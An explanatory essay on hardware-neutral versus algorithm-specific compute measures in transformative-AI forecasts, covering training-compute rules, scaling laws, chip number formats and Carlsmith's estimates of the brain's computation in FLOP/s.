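# Hardware-neutral and algorithm-specific measures of computation in forecasts of transformative AI

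## Why forecasts of AI count computation

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. One influential way to forecast its arrival is to estimate how much computation, counted in arithmetic operations, it would take to produce such a system and how much a developer could pay for in each coming year. The forecast date is the first year in which a developer could pay for the required amount.

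Forecasters measure computation in different units. Some count operations without specifying an algorithm, for example when they estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations per second. Others count the operations that the algorithms of a given year would need, using terms such as "2020 FLOP" or "effective compute". Converting between the two requires assumptions about how good algorithms are and how fast they improve, and those assumptions can change a forecast by years.

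Transformative AI is defined by its effects. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* uses the term for systems that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) asked a narrower question. As summarised by the research group Epoch AI, it asked when a project could afford to train a single model whose copies, running in large numbers, would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Neither specifies the system's design, so forecasters need a measurable quantity to stand in for one.

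### Operations, parameters and tokens

A FLOP is one floating point operation, such as the addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measure a quantity of computation, while FLOP/s, floating point operations per second, measure a rate. The essay series *Transformative AI and Compute* likens the quantity to the distance of a trip. The task fixes the distance, and the vehicle determines how long the trip takes. A machine that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, a unit known as a petaflop/s-day. Many writers abbreviate both the quantity and the rate as "FLOPS", so readers may need to check which one a number refers to.

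Training compute is all the FLOP used to produce a model, although published figures usually cover only the final training run, not the trial runs before it. Runtime compute is the FLOP used to run the model afterwards. Both grow with the number of parameters, which are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. For a language model, both also grow with the number of tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that the model reads and writes.

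For a dense network, meaning one that uses every parameter on every token, two rules of thumb give the cost. To process a token, the network multiplies some number by each parameter and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations, so running the network takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training adds a backward pass, in which the computer works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error, and the backward pass takes about twice as much work as the forward one. Two plus four gives 6 FLOP per parameter per token. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens:

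runtime compute per token ≈ 2N

training compute C ≈ 6ND

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on one trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A thousand chips, each performing 10^15 FLOP/s, would finish in just under a week if they never had to wait for data, though real chips do. Running the model takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and the computation used for training would be enough for three billion such answers. After training, the same thousand chips could run half a million copies of the model at once, each producing ten tokens a second. This is one reason forecasters concentrate on training, since a developer with enough chips to train a large model can usually run a great many copies of it.

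Both rules come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) and are good enough for most purposes. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted every operation for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were 0.99 to 1.10 times 6ND. The rules leave out the computation used to compare each token with the earlier ones in view. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, this adds a fraction of roughly n/(12d), where n is the number of tokens in view and d is the width of the network's internal vectors. With a width of 10,000, the addition is under 1 percent for a text of 1,000 tokens and over 80 percent for one of 100,000. The rules also overstate the computation used by a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, unless N counts just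 the parameters in use.

### Why scale looked like a predictor

A count of operations helps a forecaster only if it predicts what the resulting model can do. The main evidence that it might do so came from scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's size, its training data and its pretraining loss. Pretraining loss is the model's average error in predicting text after the first training stage. Perplexity, the exponential of this loss, is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between.

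Kaplan and colleagues trained language models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion. Loss fell smoothly as a power of computation over about eight orders of magnitude, with each tenfold increase in efficiently used compute multiplying the loss by about 0.89. The network's shape mattered little; changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 barely changed the loss when the total number of parameters stayed the same. This suggested that forecasters could ignore many details of a future model and still predict something about its performance.

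Hoffmann and colleagues, working at the AI company DeepMind, trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula that most later work uses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the part that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. Their published constants turned out to be off, partly through rounding and partly because their fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and obtained

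L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For the model with 100 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, this gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.072 + 0.085, or about 1.97. Ten times the parameters and ten times the text, which together take a hundred times the computation, would bring the loss down to about 1.89. The removable part of the loss would fall by more than half, but the total would change little because 1.817 of it cannot be removed.

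A forecaster can use training compute, C, in place of the formula's two inputs, model size N and data D, if developers split compute between them in the best way. Since C ≈ 6ND, choosing N for a fixed budget also settles D, as D = C/(6N). A very large model would be trained on too little text, while a very small one could not make use of all its text. The loss is lowest in between, where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the best split is around 20 tokens per parameter. If the developer always chooses it, the removable part of the loss depends only on compute and falls as C^(−0.18), so every tenfold increase in C removes about a third of what remains.

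That result holds for a developer who wants the lowest loss from a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that developers often train a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, accepting less efficient training to get a model that needs less computation to run.

Forecasters also had practical reasons to count computation. Epoch AI pointed out that several designs that succeeded in the deep-learning era were decades old and became competitive only once researchers had enough computing power to train them. Computation is also easier to measure than the quality of data or algorithms, which has no agreed unit. And when most of these forecasts took shape, a count of pretraining operations captured nearly all training compute. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* puts pretraining at 90 to 99 percent of the total when officials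 were drafting the EU's AI Act.

The evidence was weaker than the smooth curves suggest, for two reasons. First, forecasts of transformative AI usually extrapolate to far more computation than the runs they are based on. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts large runs from small ones, and found that its errors grow as the gap in computation between them widens. Second, loss measures how well a model predicts text. No scaling law gives the loss at which a model could run a research laboratory, so forecasters have to estimate the required computation some other way.

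### Required and affordable computation

The common form of these forecasts has two curves. One is the computation required to train a transformative model. The other is the computation that the best-funded project can afford in each year t:

affordable(t) = spending(t) × FLOP per dollar(t)

The forecast date is the first year in which affordable(t) is at least as large as the requirement. Forecasters do not know the requirement, so they assign it a probability distribution spanning many orders of magnitude. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of that distribution at or below affordable(t) for that year, sometimes adjusted for factors the model leaves out.

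Algorithms are a third factor. If a better algorithm halves the computation needed for the same result, the forecaster can either halve the requirement or double the affordable amount, and the forecast date is the same either way. A forecast that assumes algorithms improve should make exactly one of these adjustments.

A simplified case shows how much depends on this factor. Suppose the requirement is 10^30 FLOP with today's algorithms and the largest affordable run is 10^26 FLOP. The gap is four orders of magnitude, or about 13.3 doublings. Cotra's rates, as Epoch AI summarises them, had spending on the largest run doubling every two years after 2025 and the price of computation halving about every two and a half. Together they supply 0.9 doublings a year, and the gap closes in about 15 years. Now let algorithms improve as well, with efficiency doubling every two and a half years, the middle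 of Cotra's range. The wait drops to about 10 years. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a much faster rate for recent models, with around six times less training compute needed each year for the same capability. At that pace the gap would close in under four years. (The arithmetic ignores the ceilings that Cotra placed on all these trends, and nobody knows whether a rate measured on today's benchmarks would carry over to a transformative system.)

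The approach also assumes that computation is the bottleneck. Karnofsky says this could make Cotra's forecast too early, because developers also have to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give a model an enormous number of attempts at tasks like scientific research, and the last of these may prove prohibitively hard. He thinks the forecast is more likely to be too late, since someone may find a method that needs far less computation than brute-force training. Epoch AI likewise suggests treating the date for training one big model as a "soft upper bound" on the date for transformative AI. This defence of the approach implies that the required number of FLOP depends on the method.

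### Two kinds of count

No one has trained a transformative model, so forecasters often use biology to estimate how much computation one would require. They start with how much computation the human brain performs, because the brain is the only system known to do the work such a model would have to do. But a brain does not execute floating point operations, and nobody can write down the algorithm it runs. The computation that developers can afford, by contrast, consists of operations that real chips will perform for a particular training method, and these methods improve every year.

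Hoffmann and colleagues' comparison of two DeepMind models shows that the training method affects performance even when the hardware does not change. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Its successor, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, the runs took 5.0 × 10^23 and 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly the same, yet Chinchilla was clearly better on a large range of tests. Under the formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, a run with Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters would reach Gopher's loss with about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, half of what Gopher used. An estimate of the computation needed for a given level of performance is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the training method.

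An algorithm-specific count is the number of operations needed to reach a stated capability with a stated set of algorithms. The funder Open Philanthropy published a framework that defines its requirement this way, as the compute that would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas and algorithms of 2020. Such a figure goes out of date as methods improve, so an analyst who keeps using it has to correct for the improvement. One way is to convert later budgets into effective compute, which is the physical FLOP multiplied by the gain in efficiency since the base year.

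The correction is now large. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That is at most about 300 times what the 6ND rule gives for GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, but the gain in ability is far larger than 300 times more computation would have produced with the algorithms of 2020.

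A hardware-neutral count gives a number of operations without specifying the machine or algorithm that performs them, as in "The brain performs 10^15 operations per second." It doesn't go out of date when a laboratory finds a better training method, but to compare it with a budget for chips, a forecaster must first estimate how efficiently an actual algorithm would use each operation. Cotra made this adjustment explicitly, raising a central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain tenfold to allow for how sophisticated the architectures of 2020 seemed.

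## What a hardware-neutral count leaves unsaid

To compare "10^15 operations per second" with a real machine, a forecaster has to decide what counts as one operation. Chip designers face the same choice when they advertise a speed, and they usually advertise several. NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, lists a separate peak speed for each kind of number that its Rubin GPU can process. (A GPU is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Rubin went on sale in 2026.)

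### What counts as one operation

Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. Sixty-four bits hold about 16 significant digits, while an 8-bit format can distinguish at most 256 values and a 4-bit format only 16. Shorter numbers need less circuitry to multiply and less time to move, so a chip can process more of them per second. Physics simulations often need 64 bits because rounding errors build up. Neural networks work with much coarser rounding, and AI developers have moved from 32 bits to 16 and then to 8 or fewer.

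The table compares Rubin's peak speeds with an estimate of 10^15 operations per second for the brain. The speed for 8-bit integers comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*, and the others come from NVIDIA's specifications.

| Number format | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Rubin chips needed for 10^15 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | 33 | 30 |
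| 32-bit floating point | 130 | 7.7 |
| 16-bit floating point | 4,000 | 0.25 |
| 8-bit floating point | 17,500 | 0.057 |
| 8-bit integer | 250 | 4 |
| 4-bit floating point, dense | 35,000 | 0.029 |
| 4-bit floating point, sparse | 50,000 | 0.02 |

Depending on the row, the brain is equivalent to anywhere from a fiftieth of one of these chips to 30 of them. Bit width explains only part of the spread. The two 8-bit formats differ 70-fold in speed because designers give more chip area to the formats they expect customers to want. In the generation before Rubin, NVIDIA reduced integer and 64-bit speed to raise 4-bit speed by up to 50 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025).

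A mismatch between rows can shift a forecast by years. In the simplified forecast of the previous section, spending and cheaper hardware together supplied 0.9 doublings of computation a year. A forecaster who had 32-bit operations in mind for the requirement but counted the budget in Rubin's 8-bit operations would be off by a factor of 135, which is about seven doublings, or nearly eight years at that rate.

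Different ways of counting multiply-adds cause a smaller discrepancy. Chip designers count each paired multiplication and addition as two operations, as do the 2N and 6ND rules. Writers on the brain often treat a signal's effect on one connection between neurons as a single multiply-add, so their "10^15 operations" could mean 10^15 FLOP or twice that. In the simplified forecast, a factor of two corresponds to a little over a year.

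The word "sparse" in the last row of the table means that the chip skips multiplications by zero. NVIDIA's earlier H100 can do this only if at least two numbers in every group of four are zero. Its advertised speed of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second includes the skipped multiplications. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, a guide to the chips in its computing cluster, notes that the figure halves without sparsity. A model without this pattern of zeros runs at the lower, "dense" speed.

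Some models also use only part of their network at each step. A mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them on each token needs about 10^11 FLOP per token, while a dense model of the same size needs 2 × 10^12. The brain poses a similar problem because most of its neurons are silent at any moment. If it has 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each receives one signal a second, 10^14 signals arrive every second. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a signal had arrived, would make 10^17 updates per second.

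All the speeds in the table are also peaks, which a chip reaches only if its arithmetic units never wait for data. Well-optimised training runs typically achieve 35 to 50 percent of peak, and poorly optimised ones 10 to 20 percent. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for training Llama 3.1 405B. At 40 percent of peak, the thousand chips in the earlier example would take about 17 days to finish the training run, rather than just under a week.

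Some work uses far less of a machine's peak speed. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku reaches roughly 450 petaFLOP/s (450 × 10^15 FLOP/s) on the main TOP500 test, which solves dense systems of equations. On a second test, whose equations consist mostly of zeros, it reaches 16 petaFLOP/s, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), because it has to fetch many numbers and does little arithmetic with each. Brain estimates based on signals count events that actually happen, so comparing them with a chip's peak speed overstates the chip's performance.

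### Instructions, synaptic operations and traversed edges

Some authors did not use FLOP. Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) measures computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). An instruction may add two numbers, but it may also fetch a number from memory or jump to another part of the program. Scaling up from the retina, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

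Moravec's rating of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, depended on the task. Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec multiplied the two figures and rated the machine at about 3 million MIPS for chess. He rated it at only 1,000 MIPS for anything else. He likewise rated people at 100 million MIPS for overall behaviour but less than a millionth of a MIPS for general-purpose calculation.

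Moravec estimated how large a general-purpose computer would have to be to imitate the machine or the person, given efficient programs. His unit is therefore less neutral than it looks, because it depends on how efficient those programs are. An equally good chess program that needed 1,600 instructions per position would have lowered Deep Blue's rating tenfold without any change to Deep Blue.

A synaptic operation is the arrival of one signal (a spike) at one synapse. The brain has 10^14 synapses, each receiving about one spike a second, so it performs around 10^14 synaptic operations per second. To convert this into FLOP/s, an analyst has to choose how many FLOP to count for each operation. Joe Carlsmith's report for the funder Coefficient Giving allows 1 to 100, which leads to his central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s.

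In one forum argument over converting synaptic operations to FLOP, a critic argued that a GPU can multiply any two numbers a programmer gives it, while a synapse performs one noisy operation that nobody can reassign. Many synapses may also add nothing to the result. A defender of the comparison answered that GPUs waste much of their effort multiplying by numbers close to zero, and people still count those operations. That answer is fair for comparing hardware, but a forecaster can't use it to work out how many FLOP a program would need to do what the brain does, because the program might not have to reproduce every synaptic operation. The essay *Brain Efficiency* lists the quality of the brain's software as a separate kind of efficiency and leaves it aside.

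Traversed edges per second (TEPS) measures communication within a computer. In the benchmark, the computer builds a large random network of points joined by links, called edges, then searches outward from a starting point. Its score is the number of edges it follows each second. The search involves little arithmetic, and the computer spends most of the time reading memory and passing messages between processors.

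The research group AI Impacts applied this unit to the brain, in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015), partly because spikes are easier to count than computations. Nobody knows in detail how the brain represents what it computes, but spikes carry most of its long-distance messages. The group's estimate is

brain TEPS = number of synapses × average spikes per second

= (1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14) × (0.1 to 2)

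= 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14

AI Impacts estimated the brain's communication with the same multiplication that gives synaptic operations, but compared the result with a computer benchmark that tests communication instead of arithmetic. It assumed that following an edge in the benchmark is equivalent to sending a spike, and ignored communication inside neurons, so the estimate may be too low. The benchmark's networks also have only about 32 links per point, compared with 3,600 to 6,400 per neuron in the brain.

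The number of brains a computer equals depends heavily on the test. In November 2025, a cluster of 8,192 H100s set a record of 410 trillion TEPS, according to NVIDIA. By AI Impacts' range, that equals 0.6 to 23 brains. The same cluster has a dense 8-bit peak of 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which would be 16,000 brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each.

Ranking machines by TEPS can also change their order. In June 2025 Fugaku came seventh on the TOP500 and sixth on a test that allows lower-precision arithmetic, but first in TEPS, according to Fujitsu's *Supercomputer Fugaku retains first place worldwide in Graph500 rankings* (2025). A machine with fast links between its processors can score higher in TEPS than one with far more arithmetic units.

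AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* tries to convert the group's TEPS estimate for the brain into FLOP/s. Eight supercomputers had averaged 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s, with a median of 1.9 billion. Using the median gives 0.9 to 33.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain. This assumes that brains have the same ratio of TEPS to FLOP/s as computers, which AI Impacts had not investigated.

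The H100 record shows that the ratio of TEPS to FLOP/s depends on numerical precision. The cluster achieved about 1.5 billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s of 64-bit peak performance, close to the older machines, but only 0.025 billion per trillion FLOP/s of dense 8-bit peak performance. Using the 8-bit ratio to convert the same TEPS estimate for the brain would raise the FLOP/s estimate about 75-fold, to between 7 × 10^17 and 2.5 × 10^19.

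### How much power a brain-scale computation needs

A forum dispute about energy arose from the same confusion. One participant took 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, divided it by 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, a figure for existing hardware, and got 200 kilowatts, which would cost about $20 an hour in electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts. Another participant replied that the 200-kilowatt figure was three orders of magnitude too high. NVIDIA's A100, a GPU from 2020, could perform more than 10^15 low-precision operations per second on 250 watts.

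The second participant also preferred 10^14 operations per second for the brain, counting one operation for each spike at a synapse, but thought this mattered little. Most of the disagreement was about operations per joule. The first participant's figure seemed to come from a list of supercomputers, which the TOP500 ranks by 64-bit arithmetic, according to R&D World. The A100's figure was for 8-bit integers and included operations on zeros that the chip skips.

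The H100's specifications make it possible to split up the gap, since NVIDIA gives its speed in each format and a maximum power of 700 watts. For 10^15 operations per second:

- At the supercomputer rate of 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, the power is 200 kilowatts.
- At the H100's 64-bit peak, it is 21 kilowatts.
- At its dense 8-bit peak, it is 350 watts.
- At its sparse 8-bit peak, it is 180 watts.

Precision accounts for a factor of 58 and sparsity for a factor of two. The remaining factor of about ten probably arises because the supercomputers used older chips, needed power for the rest of the machine, and were listed at measured speeds.

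Neural networks don't need 64-bit arithmetic, so the lower figure is the better guide for AI, and the first participant largely accepted this. But that participant suspected that GPUs are so efficient only because they reuse each number they fetch many times, and that operations on arbitrary numbers from memory would use more energy. The other participant answered that GPUs are also more efficient than ordinary processors at those operations, though by a smaller margin. A few hundred watts is therefore closer to a minimum than to an expected value.

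### Memory, bandwidth and H100-equivalents

A Rubin chip's speed depends heavily on how often a program reuses the data it reads. The chip can read 19.2 trillion bytes per second from its main memory and perform 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so a program has to perform about 900 operations on every byte it reads to keep the arithmetic units busy. A language model writing for a single user performs only two operations per parameter for each token, so with one-byte parameters the chip would run at about 0.2 percent of its peak. Companies avoid this by serving many users at once, which lets the chip apply each parameter to many tokens before fetching the next.

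A brain-sized system looks very different depending on which resource runs out first. Suppose it has 10^14 synapses, each needs one byte of storage, as Moravec assumed, and each receives one spike a second. At 10^15 8-bit operations per second, the arithmetic would occupy 6 percent of one Rubin chip. Reading a byte for every spike would take the full memory bandwidth of about five chips. Storing all the synapses, at 288 billion bytes per chip, would take nearly 350. (Many copies of one trained model could share that storage if they ran together.)

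The participant who gave the low energy figure had made a similar adjustment elsewhere. They estimated that the GPUs NVIDIA produced in 2021 were equivalent to about 5 million brains when measured by FLOP/s, but to around 5,000 if memory capacity was the main constraint.

In 2026 some hardware analysts argued that forecasters can no longer track computing power with peak FLOP/s and a few similar figures, because chip designs are diverging. Groq's chips, for example, lack the separate main memory that GPUs use. They keep data on the chip itself and move it at 150 trillion bytes per second, about eight times the rate of a Rubin GPU, but each chip holds so little that a large model needs many. A chart of the main-memory bandwidth that the industry ships would omit these chips.

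Other designs use a different basic operation. FuriosaAI, for example, builds its chip around an operation more general than matrix multiplication, and the analysts argue that the chip's FLOP are not comparable with a GPU's. They propose a separate forecast for each type of design, based on whether arithmetic, memory, manufacturing or software currently limits it. They also expect GPUs to remain dominant until about 2028, so the older method may stay fairly accurate until then.

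Most current statistics still reduce everything to one number. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures the world's supply in H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak dense 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak dense 8-bit speed of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Counting this way assumes that 8-bit speed is what matters and that published specifications are a fair guide to real speed. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because AI companies now widely use 8-bit formats to train and run models, and it describes the measure as an imperfect proxy. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses 16-bit speed for chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic. A chip that was twice as fast as an H100 at 16 bits but had no 8-bit mode would count as one H100, because an H100 is itself twice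 as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

Epoch AI also says that precision rarely matters, since halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. That holds for the H100 but not for Rubin, which is more than four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16. One Rubin equals 8.8 H100s by dense 8-bit speed, 4.0 by 16-bit speed, 5.7 by memory bandwidth and 3.6 by memory capacity. The two chips are about equally fast in 64-bit arithmetic.

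US export rules multiply a chip's speed by bit width, as does Epoch AI when it tracks performance per dollar, but the result can still depend on the precision used. In trillions of bit-operations per second, the H100 scores about 15,800 at both 16 and 8 bits, while Rubin scores 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at 8.

These differences also affect policy and forecasts. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated the American advantage over China in computing power at 21 to 49 times, depending on whether it counted 4-bit or 8-bit operations. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will reach 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 16 bits. That machine will count as 20 million H100-equivalents if its chips double their speed at 8 bits, as the H100 does, or as 44 million if they speed up as much as Rubin does.

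## How the brain is given a figure in FLOP/s

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. He counted the signals that brain cells send one another, scaled up from parts of the brain whose work a computer can already do, looked for physical limits in the brain's energy supply, and compared how fast brains and computers move information. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

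An estimate of the FLOP/s that would be enough to match the brain may be higher than the minimum needed. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge anyone knows of is steel. An engineer could work out how many bricks would be enough to replace the steel, but a better design might use far fewer, and the engineer could know the number without knowing how to build the bridge.

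Carlsmith claims that a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s could match the brain "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". He does not estimate how hard the software would be to create, or how much computation its training would take. He also assumes that the computer has enough memory and moves data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. In 2020 ten of NVIDIA's V100 chips, at about $10,000 each, had a combined peak of 10^15 FLOP/s. If Carlsmith is right, $100,000 would probably have bought enough computing power to match a brain, but nobody had the software to do it.

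### Counting signals between neurons

The brain has about 10^11 neurons. A neuron's spikes travel along a fibre to its synapses, where they can trigger the release of chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. That neuron fires its own spike if its voltage passes a threshold. Carlsmith reasons that what happens inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only through the signals the cell sends to other cells. A program that reproduced those signals could leave out most of the chemistry.

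He starts with the number of spikes that arrive at synapses each second:

number of synapses × average firing rate

= (10^14 to 10^15) × (0.1 to 1 per second)

= 10^13 to 10^15 per second

Many earlier estimates used a higher firing rate, often around 100 spikes per second. Some neurons can fire that fast, but spikes use a lot of energy. Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, could average about 0.16 spikes per second, or 0.94 on assumptions that understate the energy each spike uses. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Experimenters have often recorded higher rates, perhaps because their methods tend to pick out the most active cells. Carlsmith doubts that the average is as high as 10, but if it were, the top of his range would rise tenfold.

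The next input is the number of FLOP for each arriving spike. The simplest model needs one, to add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith's upper figure is 100. Sarpeshkar estimated that it takes 40 FLOP to model the channels in the receiving cell, which open and close over some 20 milliseconds after a spike arrives. The other 60 allow for anything else the simple model misses.

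Low: 10^13 spikes × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s

High: 10^15 spikes × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s

Between the two, 10^14 spikes at 10 FLOP each come to 10^15.

The program also has to work out when each neuron fires. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but a synapse receives a spike once a second at most on these figures, while the program may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second. The cost depends on the model of the neuron:

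| Model of a neuron | Cost | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 FLOP every millisecond | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 120 FLOP every 0.1 milliseconds | 1.2 million | about 10^17 |

A ReLU, common in artificial neural networks, turns a negative total into zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. Izhikevich's model uses two equations to reproduce many of the firing patterns biologists have recorded. The Hodgkin-Huxley model tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more detailed than necessary, so he uses it for his upper figure and again gets a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

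Learning requires additional computation, because experience changes the synapses' weights. A simple rule that adjusts a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it joins takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the method that trains most AI models, would roughly double the computation needed to run the network. Some theorists think each synapse needs several interacting variables so that new memories do not overwrite old ones, and Carlsmith's very rough estimate for one such model is 2 to 30 times the computation needed for a single weight. He allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for all of this. New connections grow too slowly to add much to the total. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 percent of the tiny outgrowths that carry synapses disappeared and formed over two weeks.

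Brains also signal through chemicals that drift to whole groups of cells, direct electrical connections between some pairs of neurons, and cells called glia that respond to activity at synapses. Carlsmith adds nothing for these. Most are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes, though he is less sure about the electrical connections, which are very fast. Adding up the budgets for synapses, firing and learning would give a range of 3 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. He keeps the range at 10^13 to 10^17 because the inputs are far too rough for a factor of three to matter.

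The main doubt about this method is whether spikes and synapses are the right level of detail. Updating every synapse each millisecond, as in the simulation mentioned earlier, would raise the estimate to at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. But the same method greatly overestimates a computer's performance. A V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked, and allowed one FLOP per transistor per tick, would estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. That is 200,000 times the actual figure of about 10^14 FLOP/s, because a single multiplication takes thousands of transistors.

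A program might not have to model every neuron, because recordings suggest that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. A working simulation of a simple animal would help settle the question, but as of 2020 nobody had one. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, yet no simulation had reproduced the real worm's behavior across a wide range of situations.

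### A network that imitates one neuron

Beniaguev and colleagues produced the best-known evidence that simulating a neuron might take far more computation than these models assume. They began with a detailed simulation of one large cortical neuron, fed it random signals at its synapses, and trained a neural network to predict what the simulated cell would do in each millisecond. The task required a deep network with seven layers of 128 channels each, which predicted spikes very accurately and accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in the cell's voltage.

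Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which let signals that arrive close together reinforce one another. When the researchers removed the receptors' effect from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith worked out what the large network costs to run, and Beniaguev told him the estimate looked about right. The first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time-steps for each of its 128 channels. The other six do the same with the 128 channels of the layer below:

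First layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128 = 5.7 million multiply-adds

Other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million multiply-adds

That comes to roughly 10 million multiply-adds per millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. If each of the brain's 10^11 neurons needed as much computation, the total would be 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. This is two million times Carlsmith's central figure, and more than he thinks the job is likely to require.

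A smaller network might do as well. Beniaguev and colleagues describe their network's size as an upper bound, and *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that their results were nearly as good with four layers as with seven. But the first layer performs most of the computation, so removing three layers and keeping the width of the others would reduce the total by only about a fifth.

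The estimate also depends on choices that have little to do with the neuron. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* describes a version of the network with four layers of only 40 units. It has 31 million adjustable weights, compared with 9.2 million in the original, mainly because it uses time-steps of 0.2 milliseconds rather than one. If it uses each weight once per time-step, as the original does, it needs 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s per neuron. The total for the brain would then be 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s, about 15 times higher, without any new evidence that neurons do more computation.

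The number of layers needed also depends on what the network has to predict. In 2003, Poirazi and Mel found that two layers were enough for a similar kind of cell, one for the dendrites (the branches that collect its inputs) and one for the cell body. *Dendrites and Efficiency* explains that studies of that kind matched a neuron's average firing rate over time. Beniaguev and colleagues tried to match individual spikes and the voltage between them. Neuroscientists still disagree about how often the exact timing of a spike matters, and Carlsmith guesses that the firing rate is enough in many contexts but not all.

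Another argument is that the structure of dendrites should make them add little computation to a model. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes one FLOP, and each non-linear step, such as applying a threshold, takes 10. A model without dendrites needs 1,010 FLOP per time-step. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply a non-linear step before passing the result to the cell body, the total is 1,120, only 11 percent more. Because dendrites branch like a tree, there cannot be more non-linear steps than inputs, which limits the total to about 11 times that of the model without dendrites. But the argument holds only if the program already updates every input at every time-step. Carlsmith's estimate for synapses counts only the spikes that arrive, and he notes that computing 100 branches every millisecond could easily raise it a hundredfold.

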